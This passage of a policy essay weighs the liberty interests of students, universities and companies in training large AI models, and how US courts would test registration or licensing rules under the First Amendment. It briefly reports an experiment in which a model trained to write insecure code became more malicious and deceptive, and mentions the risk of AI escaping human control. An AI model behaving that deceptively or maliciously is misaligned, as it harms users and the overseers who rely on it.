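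In *Can Economic Liberties Be Basic Liberties?*, Samuel Freeman, a follower of Rawls, raises two objections to Tomasi's longer list of basic liberties. The first is that a liberty is basic only if all citizens need it for the moral powers, and most people direct their own lives well without owning capital. The second is that basic liberties can't give way to efficiency or the public good, so Tomasi's list would seem to rule out school taxes and laws against price-fixing.

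In *Reply to Samuel Freeman*, Tomasi answers the first objection by comparing economic liberty to political liberty, which matters both to people who love campaigning for presidential candidates and to people who can't stand it. Similarly, he argues, everyone has an interest in deciding whether to own a firm, join a cooperative or work for a wage, even if few people want to own a firm. He answers the second objection by limiting the economic liberties he protects, which include no right to fix prices or to keep all of one's pre-tax income.

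If Tomasi's theory allows competition law, it can hardly forbid a register of large training runs, because registration leaves founders in charge of their businesses. He would find it harder to accept a licence that officials could refuse at will. Even recognising more economic liberties as basic need not mean light regulation. Tomasi reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson agrees with him that Rawls protects too little economic liberty, but wants the state to regulate it heavily.

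The critics have the stronger argument about which liberties belong on the list of basic ones. Patten (2014), in *Are the Economic Liberties Basic?*, reads Tomasi as arguing that a liberty is basic if it protects activities that people find highly meaningful. But people also find meaning in hobbies, sport and guns, and if all of these became basic, the state could do little for people who have legal freedom but lack money. Patten imagines Betsy, who has the same dream and legal rights as Amy but cannot get a loan. Extra protection for economic liberty does nothing for Betsy and may stop the state from helping her.

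Von Platz instead faults Tomasi for often asking what would let people develop the moral powers fully, when Rawls asks what they need to develop them adequately. Almost any extra option helps someone develop a little further, so Tomasi's version of the test excludes very little. Von Platz also thinks Rawls's own argument is incomplete, because Rawls says so little about why most economic liberties fail the test. Pierson (2015), in *Dream Capitalism*, is more confident that Rawls had good grounds for leaving productive capital off the list.

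In any case, developers might not like the implications of Tomasi's view. Layman (2016), in *The Fair Value of Economic Liberty*, argues that if economic liberties are basic, the state must make citizens with similar talents and dispositions roughly equally able to use them. On that argument, a company that claimed a basic economic liberty to train large models might also have to accept that the state has a duty to buy chips for its competitors.

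Registration barely restricts a company's liberty to train a large model. A licensing requirement stops the company from using its chips for this valuable purpose until officials approve, though it can run existing models on them or rent them out in the meantime.

### Choice of occupation

Individual engineers and researchers have an interest in choosing their own work. Patten explains that this freedom is basic because most people spend much of their waking lives at work, so it would be harsh for the state to assign them to jobs. A register of training runs would not assign anyone to a job, and if training required a licence, people could still study machine learning, work in it and change employers, much as nuclear engineers can although every reactor needs a licence.

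Patten also thinks the right to start a business plausibly belongs to this freedom. The founder of a new AI laboratory therefore has a better claim than a company that has been training models for years. If officials refuse her a licence, she cannot do the work she chose in the way she chose, though she can still build a business on other companies' models.

A rule comes much closer to the core of the liberty interest when it closes a whole line of work. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an international regime that would ban training above a compute threshold and also restrict research that might undermine the ban, such as work on making AI more capable in general or on distributed training, which spreads a run over many sites. An expert in distributed training would lose her speciality under that regime, even if she had never trained a large model.

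### Scientific inquiry

Freeman counts scientific expression among the basic liberties, but it does not follow that every experiment is a basic liberty. A physicist may publish what she likes about fission and still need a permit to keep plutonium, because the plutonium could hurt people who never agreed to the experiment. A moral claim to freedom of research is strongest for asking questions, arguing and publishing, and it weakens as the equipment becomes more dangerous to others.

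Some questions can still be answered only by training a model. Researchers can't study how a model learns over trillions of tokens, for example, unless someone trains one and gives them access. This is part of the case for Apertus, a family of models from two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) argues that research institutions should work on large language models directly. The project releases its weights, data, code and training recipes so that others can examine the whole process. If a licensing office refused such a project, other scientists would also lose the chance to study it.

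Much research on training needs far less computation than the European threshold. *LinMix* (2026), which studies how to choose a model's data mixture, used thousands of models with 30 to 100 million parameters and then trained larger ones with 1 billion and 4 billion. By the rule of thumb for training compute, one of the 4-billion-parameter runs took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of that threshold. A licence requirement at that level would not have applied to any of this work.

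Companies can also appeal to freedom of inquiry, but secrecy weakens their claim. One reason to protect research is that other people can check the findings and build on them. If a company publishes neither its methods nor its weights, its claim rests almost entirely on its own staff's curiosity.

Registration restricts research little unless developers have to disclose unpublished ideas. A licensing requirement can delay or prevent an experiment. The research restrictions in *The Closing Window* would go further than either, because someone could break them just by working out a good idea on paper.

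### Expression and association

Developers influence what a model will say by choosing its data and training its behaviour. The Apertus team publishes a charter of the principles that guide its models, which is a statement of values. People who write such principles have an interest in expression, as do people who write with the model. (How American courts treat code and weights is a separate matter.) A compute threshold hardly affects either group because it depends on the amount of arithmetic, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on poetry carries the same duties as one of the same size on tax law.

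The interest becomes strong if officials may refuse a licence because of what the model would output. Rawls treats the absence of prior restraints on the press, except in special cases, as a fixed point of free political speech. A ministry that blocked a model because the model's answers would embarrass the government would be treating developers as censors once treated printers. But a company doesn't get the same protection merely because it sells text. Freeman puts advertising and other commercial speech outside the central range of free speech.

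Freedom of association matters most to people who train a model together without forming a company. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, imagines gamers around the world lending their computers to a shared training run, as volunteers do for scientific projects such as Folding@Home. Someone would have to sign the register for the group. A licence would probably require an organisation that could apply and take responsibility, so a loose network of strangers could no longer train a model together. An ordinary company loses much less, because its owners and staff can still organise and work together on everything except the unlicensed run.

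### The public's access to models

Far more people use models than train them, and the users' interest may be closer to the moral powers. In the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), Taylor Barkley describes the computer as an amplifier of human thought, like the abacus and the slide rule. He argues that people increasingly need access to computing to take a full part in economic, civic and intellectual life. In *Access to Generative AI*, Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (2026) describe how access to a technology often begins as a privilege and becomes a right once people without it can't participate meaningfully in society. They ask whether generative AI is following that path.

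Frazier, in *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, compares AI with electricity, which rural Americans waited decades for, and with broadband, which millions still lack. Lehane (2025), in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, also wants access to be a right, though he is head of policy at OpenAI, which would sell much of it.

Suppose they are correct. A right to use AI doesn't include a right to train it, just as a right to electricity means that someone must connect your house to the grid, but not that you can build a power station without permission. The regime in *The Closing Window* would stop larger training runs but let people keep using existing systems, though it would have to monitor use as well if someone created a catastrophically dangerous system. Users would lose the better models they might have had. This is a real loss, perhaps a large one if the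 next model would have found a treatment for their illness, but they would keep the tools they rely on now.

An order to withdraw a model from the market is worse for users than a licence requirement for training one. The Cato Institute's *Locke, Meet Claude* borrows John Locke's theory that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them. It argues that as users fit AI tools to their own values and work, the tools become more like their property, and governments should need better reasons to intervene. This is a fair argument against withdrawing a model that people have spent a year adapting, but a poor one against a licence to train, because nobody has adapted a model that doesn't exist yet.

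A rule on a few producers can still restrict many users. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a dispute over whether to regulate models or their uses. Supporters of rules on models say these would burden developers and leave users free. Howard thinks licensing would instead give a few companies the full models and everyone else a restricted service, and that the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

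Suppose five companies make all the best models, and each licence to train requires the company to keep the weights secret. A hospital that wants to run one of these models on its own machines, so that patient records never leave the building, could no longer do so, even though the law doesn't mention hospitals. Users in that position have a strong objection to the secrecy condition but a weaker one to licensing itself, because companies already keep the most capable models behind their own interfaces, as Xu and colleagues point out. To blame a licence, users would have to show that it reduced the number of suppliers or stopped someone from releasing weights, and a register alone could not do either.

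### Whether a company's liberty counts for itself

In Rawls's theory, people count as full and equal members of society because they have the two moral powers. A company has neither power in his sense. Its directors can pursue a plan and keep their promises, but the company has no life of its own that could go well or badly. So its liberty matters only because restricting the company restricts people.

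A company outlives its members and sometimes makes decisions that none of them would have made alone. This may show that a company is an agent, but it doesn't show that its freedom is worth anything apart from theirs. Government departments also outlive their staff, but people don't think parliament violates a department's liberty by abolishing it.

A derivative interest can still be strong. If the state closes a newspaper, the journalists lose a means of speaking that none of them could create alone, and the readers lose a source of news. A university laboratory can have the same kind of claim, because its members do research together that none could do separately.

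We can weigh a company's interest by listing the people involved and what each of them would lose. If a licence delays a training run by three months, the owners receive their income later, the researchers spend three months on other work, and the customers wait longer for a better model. Adding a separate loss for the company would count the same losses twice.

### Cost, rarity and life plans

People commonly give three reasons why the interest in large training runs must be weak, and each supports that conclusion less than it seems to: the runs cost enormous sums, only a few companies do them, and nobody's plan for life depends on doing one.

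The cost depends on the threshold. *Olmo 3* (2025), about an open model with 32 billion parameters, prices an hour on an H100, a common AI chip, at $2. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the cost of reaching the European threshold is

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $14 million

A training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. That estimate leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and failed runs. Many feature films cost more than $14 million, and few people think film-making is a trivial freedom for that reason. Rawls distinguishes a liberty from its worth to a particular person. Poverty makes a liberty less useful to those who are poor without making the liberty itself less important.

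How much a duty burdens a developer depends partly on the cost of the training run. Suppose registration required a $500,000 audit. That would equal 0.05 per cent of the cost of a billion-dollar run, but about 18 per cent of the $2.75 million that *Olmo 3* gives as the cost of its chip time.

The small number of people who train large models also doesn't settle how much the liberty to do so matters. Tomasi argues, using the example of campaigning, that people can value a liberty few of them use. His point applies here whether or not it succeeds as a defence of dog-washing businesses. Von Platz adds that a liberty can be basic even if only some members of society need it, as with reproductive rights for women. On this he reads Rawls more generously than Freeman does.

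The claim about life plans is false as it stands, because some researchers have built their careers around training the largest models. But many people have plans that depend on expensive equipment, such as a telescope or a racing yacht, and a plan doesn't become a basic liberty because someone cares deeply about it. Most of these researchers could also continue their work by registering, getting a licence, or staying below the threshold.

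The liberty interest in a very large commercial run is usually weak because the run is mainly a use of productive assets, the researchers keep their occupation and their freedom to publish, and the public can go on using existing models. If one of those facts changes, the interest can become stronger even if the run is just as rare and expensive.

### Thresholds that reach more developers

A threshold that covers only a few very large developers today can cover many others later, because chips get cheaper and budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with a 90 per cent range from 103 to 306. Above 10²⁶ FLOP, it counts none at the end of 2024 and its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81. One company may make many of these models, so the forecasts don't show that the threshold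 will reach universities, but they do show that legislators can't assume it will keep covering only a handful of runs.

Some proposals set much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares those in proposed international agreements. The strictest would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require licensing or monitoring above 10²², and regulate chip clusters starting at the equivalent of 16 H100s. Two others would regulate training from 10²⁵ FLOP and ban it only above 10²⁷.

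Developers who give their weights away often depend on grants and have no sales from which to pay for audits. They also can't recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so they may be unable to meet a duty to correct faults after release. Legislators could reduce the fixed costs for developers with little revenue, as California already does for some duties. Whether an open model is dangerous enough to justify the burden is a separate question from how much liberty the burden takes away.

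### A student, a university and a company

Three developers show how the liberty interest changes with scale. One is a hypothetical student who repeats a run from *LinMix*, which trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 32 billion tokens. Another is the university laboratory that trained the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, with figures taken from *Apertus* (2025). The third is a hypothetical company that spends $1 billion on chip time, at the same speed and price as before.

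| | Student | University laboratory | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 233 | About 6 million | 500 million |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $466 | About $12 million | $1 billion |
| Training compute | 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Compared with 10²⁵ | 1/52,000 | Two-thirds | 72 times |

The student has the strongest interest and the least money at stake. She is learning an occupation, testing an idea, and perhaps using her own computer. If she had to ask permission, the state would in effect be licensing her education. Even a register would be a nuisance, since students may train dozens of small models in a term and abandon most of them. No compute threshold discussed here would cover her run, which uses about a fiftieth of the compute needed to reach even the 10²² limit. A hardware limit might cover it, however. *LinMix* used 16 chips of the same generation as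 the H100 for this run, and the strictest proposal would begin to regulate clusters at that number. A university cluster shared by 100 students would be well above that limit.

The laboratory has several kinds of interest at stake. Its members do research and teach, and Xu and colleagues say that the first model's training text covered more than 1,000 languages, so some users may have few alternatives. Jaggi, Bosselut and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, write that cost and difficulty have largely confined this kind of training to private companies. They call a model of this size the first of its kind for academia. A licensing rule that stopped this project would therefore take much more from public research than a rule that stopped one of several companies.

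Apertus was below the European threshold, but further training could put it above. For version 1.5, the team trained the large model on another 2 trillion tokens, which adds about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of thumb. If a law counts both stages, the total is about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another 5.8 trillion tokens would put the model above the threshold. The strictest international proposal would have prohibited even the original run.

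Filing a notice would take the laboratory an afternoon, apart from any audits and safety duties that came with it. The team estimates that a run like this needs about 90 days on 4,096 chips, and it uses a public supercomputer shared with other scientists. A licence that came a month late could set the laboratory back by more than a month, because it could lose its turn on the machine. Officials could avoid most of this harm by deciding before the laboratory books its time.

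The company has by far the most money at stake. With 200,000 chips, its run would last about 104 days, and each week of delay would cost $67 million if it had no other use for the chips. Registering would cost it almost nothing, but a slow licence could cost it hundreds of millions, which is reason enough to give officials a deadline. Nearly all of that loss would fall on investors, though, and even a large financial loss is a loss of ordinary economic freedom. The company's researchers can keep working on other projects, and its customers can keep using the previous model. The company would have a stronger claim if officials refused it a licence because of the opinions its model might express, or if it were the only supplier of something essential.

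### Weak, moderate and strong interests

A rough scale follows from these cases. It measures what people lose, before anyone weighs the danger on the other side.

| Interest | Typical cases | Facts that make it stronger | Facts that make it weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | A company registers a commercial run, or waits a short, fixed time for a licence with clear conditions | Officials can refuse at will or delay without limit; few other suppliers remain | The notice is brief, and officials keep trade secrets confidential |
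| Moderate | A university, open-weight developer or new founder needs a licence; users lose a better model that they expected | The project serves people with no good substitute; fixed costs use up much of its budget | Officials decide quickly, reduce the costs, or exempt small and public projects |
| Strong | A student needs permission for small experiments; officials judge a model by its opinions; the state forbids research or withdraws a tool that people need to take part in society | The rule reaches publication, personal computers or private use | The rule is narrow and temporary, and people can do the same thing in another way |

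The strength of the liberty interest that a licence requirement affects can change even if the law doesn't. A requirement starting at 10²⁵ FLOP would have affected mostly large companies in 2024. The same requirement would affect the Swiss universities, whose interest is at least moderate, if they trained their next model for somewhat longer.

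## Find the test a United States court would apply

United States courts decide how good the government's reasons must be by asking which liberty a rule restricts, rather than by applying a general presumption of liberty. They protect freedom of speech strongly but give very little protection to the freedom to run a business, so the law has something like the two levels that Rawls and Dworkin proposed. A developer who challenges a training rule will therefore argue that training is a form of expression, which the First Amendment protects, and the government will answer that it is an industrial process.

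### The tests in order

Courts judge ordinary economic rules by rational basis review, the most lenient test. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), opticians challenged an Oklahoma law that stopped them from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The Supreme Court accepted that the rule might be wasteful in many cases, but upheld it because legislators might have thought that customers needed a prescription often enough to justify requiring one every time. Oklahoma did not have to show that its legislators thought this, or that it was true. Under this test, the challenger has to rule out every reason that could support the law.

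A register or a licence for training would pass easily. Legislators could reasonably believe that a very large model might help someone build a weapon, and judges would not ask whether 10²⁶ operations was the right threshold or whether a fine afterwards would work as well. Developers would need to name a liberty that the Constitution specially protects to get a stricter test. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) do not think developers will find one outside the First Amendment. They expect AI rules to raise no serious problem under substantive due process, the doctrine through which courts protect some liberties that the Constitution does not list.

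Intermediate scrutiny applies when a rule is not meant to suppress speech but burdens some speech anyway. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War, and the government prosecuted him for destroying it. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), because the law helped the draft run smoothly and applied to anyone who destroyed a card, whatever they thought of the war. Under this test, the government must show that the rule serves an important aim unrelated to suppressing expression and does not burden much more speech than necessary, but it does not have to choose the rule that burdens speech least.

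The Court used this test again in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025). Congress had barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, and upheld it as a way to keep China from collecting data on some 170 million American users. The government did not have to prove that China had already misused the data, because the justices gave weight to its informed predictions about national security. A government defending a training rule would ask for the same deference, because it would also be relying on predictions.

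Strict scrutiny normally applies when a rule singles out speech for its subject or viewpoint. The government must then prove that its aim is compelling and that the rule is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts little speech beyond what the aim requires. Few laws meet this standard. Mark and Scher are encouraged by *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which a group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations on the American list of terrorist groups. The Supreme Court let the government forbid the teaching without proof that either organisation was planning to attack the United States. So even under a demanding standard, a court may accept a danger that has not yet materialised as justification for a rule, at least where national security is involved.

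### Two kinds of prior restraint

Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, in which the government blocks expression before it takes place. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds, and the difference matters a great deal for AI.

A classic prior restraint forbids a publication outright. Minnesota once let judges close "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers, and officials used the law against the *Saturday Press*, which had accused the Minneapolis police of protecting gangsters. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court struck the law down, though it said a government might stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Forty years later the Court rejected the Nixon administration's request to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

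Mark and Scher say the current standard, from the Pentagon Papers case, requires the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people. Those words come from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion. In its own short opinion, the Court said only that the government had not met its heavy burden, so the exact standard is less settled than Mark and Scher suggest, though it is plainly very high.

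The government did win once in a lower court. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked its publication. The government dropped the case after another paper published a letter with similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order. The effects of a hydrogen bomb were already known, but Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a classic prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

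A licensing scheme for speech is called an administrative prior restraint. It requires people to get permission before they speak, but it does not forbid any particular message. Courts accept such schemes if they include procedural safeguards of the kind set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). For instance, a city may require a permit for a large rally in a park, as long as officials aren't free to refuse whomever they choose.

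On this analysis, a licence to train or release a model would be an administrative prior restraint at most, while a law that made AI research secret would lead to classic prior restraints. Mark and Scher compare research secrecy with the Atomic Energy Act, which treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment someone works it out. They point out that a secrecy label alone does not stop a newspaper from publishing, and that the constitutional problem arises when officials go to court to enforce it. The research restrictions in *The Closing Window* would therefore be much harder to defend in an American court than its limits on training, even though both serve the same aim.

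### Computer code as speech

None of this helps a developer unless training involves speech. The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State* a district judge held that his source code, the text programmers write, was speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed, and in 1999 it held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they applied directly to scientific expression and gave officials almost unlimited discretion.

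People often cite *Bernstein* for more than it decided. The panel said much software is surely not expressive. Mark and Scher read the opinion as denying protection to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, but the panel left that question open. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. The opinion binds no one today, though judges may still find it persuasive.

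*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It chose intermediate scrutiny and said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied the same standard to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting it, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than the information it conveyed.

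Mark and Scher find the same pattern in later cases. Judges disagree about whether software is speech but tend to uphold rules about what it does. Mark and Scher cite, for example, *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), in which the Second Circuit upheld a requirement that sellers of automated trading software register with a federal regulator.

The newest appellate ruling makes it harder to claim First Amendment protection for code. New Jersey made it a crime to give files for 3D-printing guns to people who are not licensed manufacturers, and Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (quoted in Bearing Arms, 2026). A challenger must now set out facts showing that the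 use in question communicates ideas (The Firearm Blog, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*). Defense Distributed had not done this, so it lost before the state had to justify its law.

The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide a question it has never settled, whether code that communicates needs any further sign of expressiveness, and argued that the appeals courts now disagree on it.

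If other courts adopt the Third Circuit's approach, an AI developer will first have to show that its planned training or release is expressive. The government will have to defend its rule only if the developer succeeds.

### Whether training is expression

Mark and Scher answer by considering the parts of a model separately. People write the training algorithms in programming languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses, so the First Amendment probably protects them. It probably does not protect the weights, which are trillions of numbers that nobody discusses one by one and that serve as instructions to a machine. They compare a model to a skyscraper, which can be a work of art although its lift shafts and fire exits are purely functional. A city can regulate the fire exits without restricting the architect's expression.

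Critics could reply that the comparison fails because a language model's job, unlike a lift shaft's, is to produce language, an objection Mark and Scher set out fairly. The same parameters let the model explain a poem and write software, so the government cannot regulate the function without also affecting the expression. The side effects of training support this objection. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also became more malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. A rule about dangerous behaviour could therefore unintentionally change what a model says about politics.

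Others see developers' choices as expression. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because the sites would be her own speech. Özden (2026) has reservations about that ruling but applies it to Anthropic in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*. Anthropic's staff write a "constitution" of values and train its Claude models to follow it, so on this view the models are partly a statement by the staff.

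Elon Musk's company xAI took a similar position in April 2026, when it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts to suit the state's views on fairness and race. xAI cited *303 Creative* and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of what to show in a feed as expression. *Moody* may not support xAI's argument, because Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether that choice still counts as human expression once the platform leaves it to an AI.

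No judge has ruled on xAI's argument. The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, on equal protection grounds (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). All sides then agreed to suspend the deadlines, and on 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court could rule on a future motion (Bloomberg Law, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). The pause is therefore no evidence that training is speech. Colorado has since replaced the law with one that requires only disclosure and takes effect in January 2027, according to PulseAugur's *Colorado's AI Law Blocked by Federal Judge Amid xAI Lawsuit*.

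A developer could also argue that if a model's answers are protected speech, so is making the machine that gives them. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the first court to consider whether a language model's output is speech said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to hold that it is, and that the parties settled. Lyons thinks many outputs deserve protection. In the same case, the free speech group FIRE warns in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without protection for outputs, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what people can learn from AI or create with it. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect outputs, both as speech by the model's users and for the sake of readers, but doubt that a model has speech rights of its own.

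Even if all this is right, training may not be a form of speech. A paper mill has to obey pollution law even though it supplies newspapers, which have strong First Amendment rights. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, and saw no First Amendment issue in the loss of a place to buy books. But regulating the materials used for speech can still violate the First Amendment. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a state tax on the paper and ink used by publications. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only the largest newspapers paid. The Court reasoned that a tax that singles out the press, and a few papers within it, could become a way to punish them.

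A compute threshold shares features with both cases. It applies regardless of what a model is about, but it covers only a few companies, and most of them sell a product that people use to read and write. A court could reasonably find that the First Amendment applies or that it doesn't. A general threshold would be safer from a First Amendment challenge than a law that covered only chatbots.

Some developers have a better claim than others. Bernstein won because he used his program as scientists use papers. An American university that released its weights, data and training recipes, as the Apertus team does, could argue that the weights communicate something to other scientists. A company that keeps its weights secret can hardly make that argument.

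### When a licence would face strict scrutiny

The claim that function and expression are inseparable would be of limited help to developers. Music is expression, yet in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny when it upheld a New York City rule that performers at a Central Park bandshell use the city's sound equipment and technician. The rule was meant to control the volume, not the choice of songs. A licence that depends on a run's size and on how well the developer guards its weights is similar, so even if every part of training were expressive, the developer would probably get only intermediate scrutiny.

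Mark and Scher think the government could pass that test. Courts have accepted road safety and saving energy as important aims, and preventing a catastrophe is at least as important. The government would still need to show that its licence did not burden far more speech than necessary, which would be difficult if the licence covered thousands of small academic runs.

A court would probably apply a different test if officials decided whether to grant a licence based on what a model says. Suppose the licensing office asks a model for instructions for making a biological weapon and refuses the licence if it gives them. Mark and Scher think this check aims to prevent dangerous conduct, and contrast it with the censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They admit that a court could disagree, because weapon instructions are still text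 and the office objects to their content. The court would then apply strict scrutiny to the licence.

They believe a narrow test for weapons could survive even this. They suggest modelling it on the risk categories OpenAI and Anthropic already use, which the industry would find hard to call arbitrary. The danger would resemble the one in *Holder*, since an unlicensed model could give dangerous people help they would otherwise lack. They are less sure about the risk of an AI system escaping human control, which some judges may find too abstract.

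The aim of a licence matters too. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that licensing is poorly tailored to problems such as misinformation and bias, because people can compare a chatbot's answers with those of rival chatbots and other sources. This is a serious objection to a licence meant to make models truthful or fair, but a much weaker one to a licence meant to stop weapons, because comparing answers doesn't protect anyone from an attack.

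The speech tests are therefore more lenient toward training than release, although a licence to train stops work at an earlier stage. Officials who license a release can read the model's answers and may base their decision on them, but before a training run begins there are no answers to read. Mark and Scher discuss controls on training and release together, but a legislature that wanted to avoid strict scrutiny would have a reason to separate them.

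### Registration as compelled disclosure

A register makes companies speak, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to prevent it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards for laws that force companies to publish information. Strict scrutiny is the default. Disclosures that count as commercial speech, roughly speech connected with a sale or investment, get intermediate scrutiny under the 1980 case *Central Hudson*. The government must then show that its aim is substantial, that the rule directly advances it, and that the rule goes no further than necessary.

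The easiest standard for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer* (1985), in which Ohio disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement promised "no legal fees" if a case failed but did not mention that clients might owe court costs. Under this standard, the state may require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement reasonably relates to a substantial aim and does not unduly burden the company.

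*Zauderer* used to cover most business disclosures, but its reach is now uncertain. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is controversial. Lower courts have since found controversy in scientific disputes too. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate on that ground. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked two California laws, one requiring social media companies to report on how they handle hate speech and misinformation, and the other requiring online businesses to report on risks to children.

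California's law AB 2013 is also the test case for AI. It requires developers to post a summary of their training data, covering twelve topics such as the data's sources and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for the company while the case continues. In extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasons that the summaries are commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. A hospital, for instance, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI also argued that California was indirectly trying to influence its models' opinions, but he found nothing in the law to support this.

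The ruling is cautious. Bernal seemed inclined to think the summaries would meet the *Zauderer* standard, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had not shown at this stage that it was likely to win, though he saw "a distinct possibility" that it eventually would.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" in its brief, which MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes, and the Knight Institute, which works on free speech, supports a relaxed standard for accurate information about products (*xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). xAI wants to confine *Zauderer* to rules against deceiving customers or to speech that proposes a sale. The Institute for Law & AI warns that this would put many proposed AI transparency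 laws in doubt. The court heard xAI's request on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

A climate case from the same court is the best clue to how judges might treat a register. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided panel ruled on two California greenhouse gas laws on 9 November 2026. The panel applied intermediate scrutiny to the requirement that large companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, and left it in force. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges thought the figures work like product warnings for investors, and that they credited studies in which compulsory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent.

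The panel applied strict scrutiny to the other two duties and found them probably unconstitutional. One would have made companies report emissions by suppliers and customers, which they often have to estimate. The other would have made them publish reports on the financial risks that climate change poses to them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected to the risk reports because companies would have had to predict future laws and lawsuits and make value judgments about a politically contested subject, in a framework the state had chosen. These rulings are preliminary, and the panel did not decide whether the *Zauderer* standard could apply to the emissions figures.

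By analogy, a developer that reports the date of a run, the number of chips and the total compute is stating facts about its own operations. If it must also estimate the chance that its next model will cause a catastrophe, it is making a prediction about a disputed subject, and that requirement looks more like the climate risk report. California's SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act both require companies to publish safety frameworks, which probably fall between the two. A company can describe the tests it runs factually, but a law that specified which dangers it must treat as catastrophic would require it to state more than facts.

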